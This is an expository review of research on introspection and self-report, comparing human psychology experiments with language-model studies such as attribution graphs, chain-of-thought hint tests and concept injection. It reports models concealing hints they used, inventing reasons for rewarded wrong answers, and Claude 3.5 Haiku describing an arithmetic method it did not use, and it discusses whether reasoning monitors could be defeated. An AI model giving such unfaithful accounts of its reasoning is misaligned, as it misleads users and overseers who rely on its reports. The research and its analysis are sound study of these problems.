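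*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) suggests that many people in such experiments do notice the swaps. In the study, 41 people chose between photos on a computer and pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not pointed out, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't mention, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised. Ten participants never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

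Someone who knows the photo is wrong and explains the choice anyway is playing along, not confabulating. This makes choice blindness weaker evidence about self-knowledge, but it is still evidence. In a second experiment, which used faces as the original study did, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. The result is also a reason to word questions to language models carefully, because "Why did you choose this?" invites an explanation even from a speaker who could have said that it didn't choose it.

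### Feeling and explaining

Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's reports of how one mental event led to another. But they say that people know what they are sensing and paying attention to, and know their own emotions and plans better than an observer does. The shopper in the stocking study can tell us that she likes the rightmost pair, and the patient can tell us that his knee hurts, though either may be wrong about the cause. Davidson made a similar distinction with his example of the man who notices a fire.

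People may also misreport a feeling itself, not just its cause. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people agreed to take a second series of electric shocks. Those given a poor reason for agreeing showed weaker skin responses to the shocks and learned faster than those given a good reason, but did not report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson took this to mean that people's evaluation of the shocks had changed without their being able to say so. The reverse happened with the cream, where the reports changed but the signature did not. However, skin responses measure arousal in general, so the people may well have been right that the shocks hurt just as much.

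The stocking study is a reason to doubt a model's explanations of its answers, but not a good reason to ignore the model's reports about its goals.

### What the decoder reads and what the brain uses

Ritchie and colleagues raise an objection to decoders that is more basic than inaccuracy and would apply even to a very accurate one. They argue against the "decoder's dictum", the principle that being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. A classifier will use any difference between the conditions, including differences that the brain doesn't use.

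Their best examples come from vision, where researchers already know a lot about what each region does. A classifier can read the tilt of stripes from the primary visual cortex, even though the clusters of cells that respond to each tilt are about two millimetres wide, smaller than a typical voxel. The classifier may be relying on slight biases in how voxels sample the clusters, or on responses to the edges of the image. In another experiment, a classifier read the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from a region that specialises in motion, so choosing a region by accuracy alone would have meant choosing the wrong one.

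A brain region can represent information that researchers fail to decode from a scan. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys show that certain regions strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but researchers could not decode this from fMRI scans of the same regions. This is another reason not to treat a low pain score from a scan as proof that there is no pain.

The pain signature predicts what people say, but that doesn't establish that the brain uses the information the signature picks up. Ritchie and colleagues accept that a link to behaviour is better evidence than decoding alone, but they don't think it is enough, because the information in one region may only be correlated with the information that the brain uses to produce the behaviour. The pain signature, for example, might track how much a stimulus grabs attention. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*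 reports that painless sounds and touches produce fMRI responses very similar to those produced by painful stimuli that grab attention equally. Wager and colleagues had anticipated this problem, and their comparison with photos of ex-partners is fairly good evidence that the signature picks up something more specific than attention. The comparison doesn't show that the brain uses this particular pattern to produce pain. The opioid doesn't show it either, because the drug affects much more of the brain than the pattern.

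### From brains to language models

Probes have found information that small networks don't use, which suggests that the decoder's dictum fails for language models as well. But researchers have a much better chance of testing the dictum in a model than in a person. They can read every activation exactly, without the noise that makes a single pain trial so hard to interpret. They can also steer the model along the direction that a probe reads, which nobody can do with the pain signature in a person.

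Researchers can also repeat an experiment on the same model. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not that it influenced any particular shopper, because nobody can make the same first choice twice. With a model, researchers can restore the exact starting state, rearrange the stockings, and find out whether that particular choice depended on their order. Johansson and colleagues had to discard later trials because people became suspicious after noticing one swap. Researchers can avoid this problem with a model by resetting it to its state before it detected a swap.

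Reports are a weaker standard for models than for people. People have similar nervous systems and learn the word "pain" partly by being hurt, so we can reasonably expect a stranger's report of pain to depend on the same kind of state as our own. A language model learns the word from text by people who have been in pain, and could describe pain convincingly whether or not it had a similar state. If researchers trained a probe on a model's reports of distress, the probe might detect only the state that makes the model write such sentences, like the hypothetical fluency state behind "I am confident".

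The comparison with outsiders becomes more important because a model's training text contains many people who praise the knit of their stockings and very few who mention where the stockings were on the table. We should expect the model to give the explanation that an outsider would find plausible, and this will often be correct. To show that the model knows more than an outsider, its account has to be more accurate than that of another, equally well-informed model. Models failed this test in the grammar experiment by Song and colleagues.

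## Adding 36 and 59: a model that describes a method it did not use

The shoppers who chose stockings by position gave reasons that an outsider could have guessed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, did something similar when explaining its arithmetic, but this time researchers could trace much of what had happened inside the model. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), "carried the 1", and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

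That is the method most people learn at school. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that the model had used a different one.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps between a prompt and one word of a model's output. Its points are mostly features, and each arrow shows how much one point strengthened or weakened another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one:

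1. They train a substitute for the model's MLP layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it can use only a few features at a time, but it has to reproduce what those layers compute, not just the activation they receive. The largest substitute for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They run the prompt through the original model and copy its attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. Wherever the substitute's results differ from the original's, they add an error term to make up the difference.
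3. They calculate the strength of each arrow as A = a × w, where a is the activity of the first feature and w is the strength of its connection to the second. The arrows leading into a feature add up to its total input.
4. They remove the points and arrows that contribute little, then group similar features and label them by hand.

Feature labels are unusually easy to check for addition. The researchers ran the model on all 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and recorded when each feature was active at the equals sign. This covered every possible input in that range, so they avoided the usual problem of labelling a feature from a narrow sample of text.

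### Two paths to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of about the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and the two paths together produce that answer. (Ameisen and colleagues' fuller diagram divides the first path into a rougher and a more precise one, so there are really three.)

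The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The network needs some step like this, because a feature's input is just a weighted sum of what it receives. If f(a, b) is the input to a feature that reads the two numbers directly, then:

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A network can't get from two numbers to their sum in one such step, and the table entries are the intermediate step.

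The model's explanation is partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But the researchers describe no step that carries a 1 into the tens column; the first digit comes from the estimate. They also traced the model's answer in the conversation that included the follow-up question and found the same set of features, so the model had not switched methods when asked in words.

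### Checking the substitute against the original

All of this describes the substitute, which is a good but imperfect copy of the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a substitute can match the original's outputs while working differently inside. The error terms make the substitute's outputs match the original's on the prompt being studied, but nobody can interpret those terms. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, without explaining them.

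The researchers therefore treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it on Claude itself. They set the activity of a group of features to the negative of its normal value and watched what the original model did. When they did this to the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had only the 9 to work with. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits.

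The answer 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Suppressing the table entry for 6 and 9 was a better test. The model's answers then spread over about five numbers, so it was still estimating the size of the sum fairly precisely. Someone who knew only the schoolbook method and had lost the ones column would know the tens but have no reason to favour such a narrow range.

The same table entry is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, including academic citations. In one citation, the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A labeller who had seen only the citations might have called it a feature for bibliographies, but the intervention is good evidence that it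 is for addition.

The evidence that this model used parallel paths is strong, but it covers only one model and one kind of problem. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they publish the successes. Research on other models is mixed. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that separate sets of neurons produce the digits of a result independently and in parallel, but *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that probes could easily read carries from the activations of Llama 3 8B.

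Even if the carry can be read from a model's activations, the model may not use it, as with the bracket counts in the tiny models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests this on a Llama model. The researchers moved activations between addition problems to see whether the answer changed as a carry would change it. This seemed to work on pairs of problems chosen to differ in whether they needed a carry, but it failed completely on random pairs. The researchers had probably been moving something that was only correlated with the carry.

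### How training could produce the gap

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. When the training text contained a sum, training strengthened the connections that made the right digits more probable. The text did not show how to add within a single pass through the network, so the model developed its own method. It learned to explain addition from text written by people, who usually describe carrying, because training also made the words of their explanations more probable. Training did not reward the model for making its explanations match its method.

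This interpretation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by following the model through training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says only that it "may" be the reason.

If it is right, Haiku would have given the same explanation whatever had happened inside it. Comșa and Shanahan argue that a self-report counts as introspection only if the state or process it describes helped to cause it. By that standard, the report would have failed even if Haiku had carried the 1, because it would have been true only by luck. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* adds that a description doesn't demonstrate introspective awareness if the model could have inferred it from its own earlier outputs. Anyone who could see "36+59" and "95" could have written Haiku's explanation.

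The reply can be read more charitably as a justification of 95. People who ask "How did you get that?" often want working they can check, and the reply gives them correct working. A teacher would accept it from a pupil who had simply known the answer. But the reply is in the past tense and describes steps that the model apparently didn't take, so it would mislead a user who wanted to know how Haiku adds.

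### Reports of a process and reports of content

Haiku gave a false report about a process, but the researchers did not ask about the content of its states, such as whether it was thinking of a number near 92 or one ending in 5. The addition case gives very little evidence about whether Haiku would have answered such a question correctly, as Claude did when it named the sport it had in mind.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes how the psychologists Ericsson and Simon distinguished reporting information that a person is already attending to from explaining a decision, which takes further inference. A later review of 94 studies found that simply thinking aloud had no detectable effect on people's accuracy, on average, but having to describe or explain their thinking was associated with changes in performance. This fits the idea that explaining is an extra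 task that can go wrong in its own ways.

Reports of process and reports of content aren't perfectly distinct. "I carried the 1" implies that some state stood for that 1, so a false account of a process can include false claims about content. Reports of content also fail in their own ways. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models can notice that someone has tampered with their activations but name the wrong concept.

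A single statement about a goal can also contain both kinds of report. A model that says "I refused because I wanted to keep this user safe" is reporting a goal and claiming that the goal caused the refusal. Haiku's mistake is mainly a reason to doubt the claim about the cause.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

Haiku explained itself after answering. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first, and this text can affect the answer, so we might expect it to be a better guide to how they reached that answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer was A. Another was fake metadata containing the answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

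Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39%. For more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Training Claude to rely more on its reasoning in hard maths and coding problems raised its rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other.

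*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) objects that leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the written reasoning is unfaithful, because a network does many things in parallel and any short account of them has to be selective. The paper found that models with more room to write mentioned hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. This is a fair objection to treating 25% as a measure of dishonesty, but lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because in Anthropic's study the reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average. Anthropic's researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, mentioned it less than 2% of the time in most tests, and often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right. Those made-up reasons are more like Haiku's description of how it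 added the numbers than like leaving out a hint.

### Newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran similar tests on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained acknowledgments but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so a user who reads only the answer will usually miss them.

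The original 25% and 39% probably depend on who or what did the scoring. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young argues that faithfulness, as these tests define it, is not an objective property of a model. Three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The difficulty of the hint seems to matter more than the age of the model. In 2026, Dhoot tested 11 models from six families with simple hints and with hints that take some working out, such as "the correct answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4". (Counting A as 0, X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is C.) With simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that answer with no hint. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38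 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With the harder hints, it was never more than about 5 points, and models that used them generally wrote out the working.

That is encouraging for monitoring models by reading their reasoning, but models may have ignored some of the harder hints because they couldn't decode them. In a second experiment, models usually wrote out their working even for hints they could have decoded silently, but Dhoot interprets this as a habit that could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

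Dhoot's results also suggest where a model is most likely to make a mistake like Haiku's. Haiku can add 36 and 59 in a single pass, without writing anything down, so it did not need its explanation to get the answer. If a model had to add two 40-digit numbers column by column in writing, and used each carry it wrote to work out the next digit, its report that it "carried the 1" would be true.

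## A concept placed inside a model: can the model name it?

Claude 3.5 Haiku might have described carrying the 1 no matter what had happened inside it. Researchers can test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* with a method called concept injection. He added a known pattern to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

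### How concept injection works

Concept injection is steering combined with a question. For the word "bread", the steps are:

1. Record the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for 100 other words. The difference is the concept vector.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" about particular words into its network, and will do so on half the trials.
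3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before the question until the end of the reply, change the activations at one layer from h to h + αv, where v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection.
4. Ask the same question without an injection, to see how often the model claims to notice something that isn't there.

Another model graded the replies. To succeed, the tested model had to say coherently that it noticed an injected thought, and it had to do so before naming the correct concept. At the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one.

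Most attempts failed. After Lindsey injected "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had clearly affected the reply, even though the model wrote that it didn't detect one.

To check whether the injections made Claude more likely to say yes in general, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Claude did not say yes any more often.

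### What counts as introspection

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of its own state meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the state influences the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. A model that has just written three sentences about bread could work out from them that it has bread on its mind.
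- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

Lindsey explains the fourth criterion with an example. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it is likely to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it add "love". The answer is true and depends on the state, but the model may not have recognised anything about itself before it finished the sentence. Lindsey therefore asked Claude whether it noticed a thought at all, because a bread vector has no obvious way to produce "yes", though it has an obvious way to produce "bread". He accepts that this is only indirect evidence that the criterion is met.

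The causal standard that Comșa and Shanahan use is looser. Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald objected in 2025 that a model could meet it by reading its own transcript, which anyone else could do too. They proposed a test for privileged access instead, which requires that

reliability of the model's report > reliability of any outsider's method that costs no more computation

Haiku's account of its arithmetic fails this test, but concept injection does much better. The text is identical with and without the injection, so an outsider who reads only the conversation can only guess whether a concept was injected. The result depends, though, on who counts as an outsider. An engineer who could read the activations might detect the injection with a probe that takes little compute. The definition excludes outsiders with "special knowledge of the situation", and it isn't clear whether that rules out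 the engineer.

### Capital letters or shouting?

Lindsey made a vector he labelled "all caps" by subtracting Claude's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt in capital letters. When he injected it into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an unexpected pattern related to loudness or shouting. Lindsey counts this as a correct identification but warns that other details in the reply, such as the description of the thought as "overly intense", may be embellishment.

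Claude's report of shouting is close to the label, but capitals are a way of writing letters, and shouting is one of the things people use them to convey. The label describes how Lindsey made the vector, but the subtraction keeps everything that differed between the two prompts, which could include the shapes of the letters, emphasis and anger. By two thirds of the way through a network, activations tend to represent more abstract things than the raw text, so "shouting" may better describe what the vector represents in Claude.

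The experiment can't show this, because the grader compares Claude's answer with a label that the researchers chose. Whether "shouting" is marked right or wrong depends on how strict the grader is, but no grade can show that Claude was right and the label was wrong. The 20% figure therefore partly measures how often Claude agrees with the researchers about what their vectors mean. Lindsey acknowledges that the vectors may have meanings for the model that he didn't intend.

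Lindsey also injected Claude with random vectors and reversed concept vectors. Claude sometimes claimed to notice words such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspected that Claude was making them up, but these vectors have no labels, so he had nothing to compare the words with.

The circularity affects only the model's account of what the thought is about. Researchers can still check whether the model notices a thought, because they know for certain whether they added a vector, just as pain researchers know how hot they made the device on someone's arm.

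A fairer test would use cases where the label and the report lead to different predictions. Acronyms and number plates are in capitals but don't express shouting, while "he bellowed across the yard" describes shouting without capitals. Researchers could measure which kind of text produces activations more like the vector. They could also add the vector while Claude writes an ordinary letter, and see whether the letter comes out in capitals or just more forceful. Results that fit "shouting" better would be good evidence for the report over the label.

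*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends a similar check for explanations. If a model claims a certain feature drives its output, researchers should remove the feature and see whether the output changes. The review also says a model's reports must agree with the findings of other interpretability tools. Used alone, that requirement would bring the circularity back, because every disagreement would count against the model's report.

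### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported detecting anything in trials without an injection. Counting only coherent replies, Qwen reported 54% of injections at the best layers and Llama 32%. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

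"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. The wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete, pleasant things. If the models could partly identify the concept, we would expect near misses instead, such as "toast" for bread.

Three further experiments suggest that noticing and naming work differently:

- Lederman and Mahowald put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, as a hint. At one layer this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6% to 24%, while its rate of noticing never rose by more than about 11 percentage points at any layer.
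- They stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Qwen noticed about as often as before, but with injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
- They measured how soon Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones took longer, up to about 43 words on average at one layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that a model names the right concept only because steering makes it likely to talk about that concept. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an account of it.

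If they are right, a correct answer is not an independent check on the label. A labeller who steered the model with the bread vector would also see the word "bread" in its output. The model's report would be another effect of the vector, expressed in the first person. The report could still help confirm a label based on triggers, but no more than any other steered text could.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, give a reason to think the models have more information than this. They stopped injecting before they asked the question, then had the model pick the concept from a freshly shuffled list by giving its number. A tendency to say "bread" would not help a model answer "7", yet the answers still carried information about which concept they had injected. Random vectors of the same size shifted answers by only 0.24 percentage points on average, against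 21.1 for concept vectors. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can have lasting effects that the model doesn't recognise as its own thoughts. That seems possible, since a person with bread on her mind might pick it from a list without knowing why. The result is still fairly good evidence that the content of the injection can affect the report in ways other than making the model more likely to say a particular word.

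Some of the models' claims to notice a thought are also doubtful. At one setting where the main effect held up well, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it said yes 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it had an injected thought itself. But with injections at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had one.

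### Did you mean to say "bread"?

Lindsey also tested whether Claude could tell what it had intended to say. He showed it a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word if he had injected a vector representing that word while Claude was reading the sentence, and it sometimes invented a reason for the choice. Injecting the vector after the answer had no such effect.

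This is good evidence that Claude's reports of its intentions depend partly on its earlier internal states, not only on rereading the conversation. It also shows that a report can draw on those states and still mislead, because Claude never chose the word. The result resembles choice blindness, except that Lindsey changed the internal states as well as the answer.

### Injections and suggestions

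Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's main experiment, the claims "someone changed my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added prompts beginning "You are obsessed with X", which suggest a concept without injecting it. They used open models because they could not inject anything into Claude.

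Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B passed Lindsey's original test, but they also often described the suggestive prompts as injections. That mistake is understandable, since the only other option was to say that nothing had happened. When Singh and colleagues then let the models choose between an injection, a suggestion in the text and neither, Llama still did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "neither".

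In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude could copy out a sentence exactly and also name a word he had injected while it was reading. This suggests that Claude can keep an injected concept separate from the text it reads. But he asked for the sentence and the word in separate questions, so Claude never had to say where each came from. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for models that process images. The model has to report the injection and name the concept without claiming to see it in the picture.

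Singh and colleagues also examined experiments in which a model predicts labels that researchers calculated from its activations. In a study by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The researchers sorted the sentences into two groups by the activations they produced, showed the model examples of each, and asked it to sort new ones. It did better than chance, which looked like knowledge of its own activations.

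Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same task, using only the numbers that represent the words before the network starts processing them, and the classifiers did at least as well as the model. When the researchers used an arbitrary direction unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common group. These experiments therefore fail the privileged-access test, because an outsider can match the model with much less computation and no access to its later activations.

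Concept injection doesn't have that weakness, but Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in an activation get too large. The rule could be very reliable, but nothing in it would represent an activation as an activation. They want evidence of second-order computation, in which one of the model's states is about another. They admit that they have no direct test for this, and that a model might pass their three-way test without it.

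### How an injection leads to a "yes"

A later paper, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), examines how Gemma 3 27B gets from an injection to its report. It identifies a group of features that push the model's answer towards "no" by default. An injection activates many other features in the next few layers, and these suppress the "no" features, which lets the model say yes. When the researchers returned the "no" features to their normal activity, the model's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Noticing the injection and naming the concept depended on largely separate mechanisms, which supports Lederman and Mahowald.

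The ability to detect injected concepts seems to come from training after pretraining. The pretrained version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, first showed the ability when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

The same training may also teach models to deny having inner states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. In the blog post *qwen introspection*, Vogel reports a similar result for a smaller Qwen model. The model kept answering no, but injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.15% to 0.52%. So a model's denial of inner states is fairly weak evidence that it has none.

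*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an online essay, gives a more general reason for doubt. Models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, so little in their training would lead them to treat "I" as referring to themselves. In the essay's example, if a model seemed to introspect while predicting a stranger's Reddit post, we would probably look for some other explanation. Macar and colleagues tested something close to this. When they asked the "user" in the conversation, instead of the assistant, to detect injections, Gemma's success rate dropped but it still gave no false alarms. When they had it write a story about an AI reporting its state, it claimed to detect injections that hadn't happened. This suggests that the reports depend partly on the role the model is playing.

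Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change, the influence stays inside the network, and the report isn't a direct translation of the change into words. This is partly a dispute about the word "introspection". Even reliable detection of an anomaly reveals little about its content, which matters more for deciding between a label and a report.

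### Scoring reports without a label

Zou and colleagues' own experiment avoids the circularity. They gave models ten marked words, injected a vector at one of them or none, and asked the model which word, if any, it was. The right answer is a position, so it can be scored without deciding what the vector means. On average, Gemma 3 12B found the right position 66% of the time, Qwen3 4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 44%, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Random vectors of the same size did not produce this result, so the models were not just reacting to the vector's size. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

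*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) studies states that occur naturally. Some models send each word through only a few of their many small subnetworks, called experts. Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". With 256 experts in a layer, a model is unlikely to guess the answer, and researchers can look up the correct one.

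These tests avoid the circularity by asking which part of the model processed an input instead of what the model's states represent. A model could always correctly name the expert that processed "cat" and still be wrong about what its states represent.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, come closer to content by using preferences. They trained a model to make choices for imaginary characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Each character values an option by a hidden formula:

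U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

Each x is a feature of the machine, such as its noise or price, and each p is a random weight for how much the character cares about that feature. The researchers gave the model only examples of choices, not the formula. They then worked out the weights that best explained the model's own choices and compared them with the weights the model stated when asked in a separate conversation.

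After 1,000 training steps, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose well, but the weights it stated correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. After 3,000 steps the correlation was 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The information about preferences had also moved to earlier layers, and the researchers suggest that this let the parts of the network that put things into words use it.

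They then looked for a sign of accurate reporting that didn't require reading the reports. They trained 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but whose reports differed in accuracy, and measured how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions were more alike in the models with more accurate reports (average similarity 0.34) than in the others (0.08). This is decent evidence that the accurate reports drew on some of the same information as the choices. Singh and colleagues had worried that training in earlier experiments of this kind might have given models a separate stored description of their preferences. The shared components make that less likely here, but they don't show that the model was monitoring its own decisions.

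In this design, a model's report could be more accurate than a label. Suppose a probe picked out a state and researchers labelled it "wants a cheap machine", but the model said that noise mattered most to Gregor. His choices between cheap noisy machines and expensive quiet ones would show which was right. However, the result comes from simple preferences that researchers put into the models, and Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the opposite of how they behaved. Choices can also test a report only when there are enough of them to observe. Comparing components could eventually help with preferences that rarely show up in behaviour, but so far the researchers have checked it only on models whose choices they could observe as often as they liked.

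## Models trained to put their own activations into words

The Qwen model that learned to choose washing machines got better at stating its preferences without being trained to report them. Other researchers have trained models directly to describe activations in words. Some train on answers that interpretability tools have already produced. Others reward a description if a second model can rebuild the activation from it, which requires no existing answers.

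### Learning from interpretability tools

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) set three tasks. For each, they experimented on a target model to get the right answers, then trained an explainer model, often a copy of the target, to give the same answers.

1. Describing features. The researchers put a feature's direction into the explainer's input in place of a word and ask what kind of text activates it. If the feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The training answers are labels from a public database.
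2. Predicting the effect of a swap. They run the target on "Paris is the capital of" and replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the target's answer changes, and to what.
3. Predicting the effect of a hint. They add a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question. The explainer has to predict how the target's answer would change without it.

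The target stays fixed while the explainer learns, so even a copy is really describing the model it used to be.

After training, Qwen3-8B gave a fully correct answer about itself on the swaps 64% of the time, up from 5%. On the hints it improved from 9% to 83%. Before training, it predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half involved a change. Llama 3.1 8B, trained in the same way to explain Qwen, reached 54% on the swaps and 58% on the hints.

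The explainers sometimes did better than the labels they learned from. The researchers reviewed 100 feature descriptions that had received the lowest possible score, and attributed only about 27% of those scores to real mistakes by the explainer and about 44% to poor labels in the database. For example, one feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Its database label was about technical terms for computation, while the explainer described phrases that mark a comparison or contrast. This is possible because bad labels tend to be bad in different ways, so a model that learns the general pattern can avoid some of the individual errors, though not the ones all the labels share. The database labels describe what triggers a feature but not what it does, so an explainer trained on them will tend to leave that out too.

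### Does it help to be the same model?

Li and colleagues argue that models have privileged access to their own computations, because a model trained to explain itself does so more accurately than another model trained to explain it. The table gives two scores, each out of 100, for how well several explainers described Llama 3.1 8B. The first measures how closely their descriptions of features matched the database labels. The second measures how well their descriptions of whole activations predicted which text would produce similar activations.

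| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than Qwen or a much larger Llama model did. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier release with the same architecture and similar training, explained Llama 3.1 8B about as well as it explained itself. When the models had to explain features of Gemma 2 9B, a version of Gemma fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 57, while Gemma 2 9B itself scored 43.

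The advantage therefore seems to come from shared architecture and training, which give two models similar activations, rather than from being the same model. The results for the 70B model support this. An explainer of a different size needs the target's activations translated into its own format, and the 70B model closed much of the gap when the researchers trained that translation beforehand.

The hint task is harder to explain this way because the explainer receives only text, not activations. But a copy of Qwen usually answers questions as Qwen does, so it could work out Qwen's answers with and without the hint. Singh and colleagues similarly note that an earlier result, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, is consistent with a model simulating itself.

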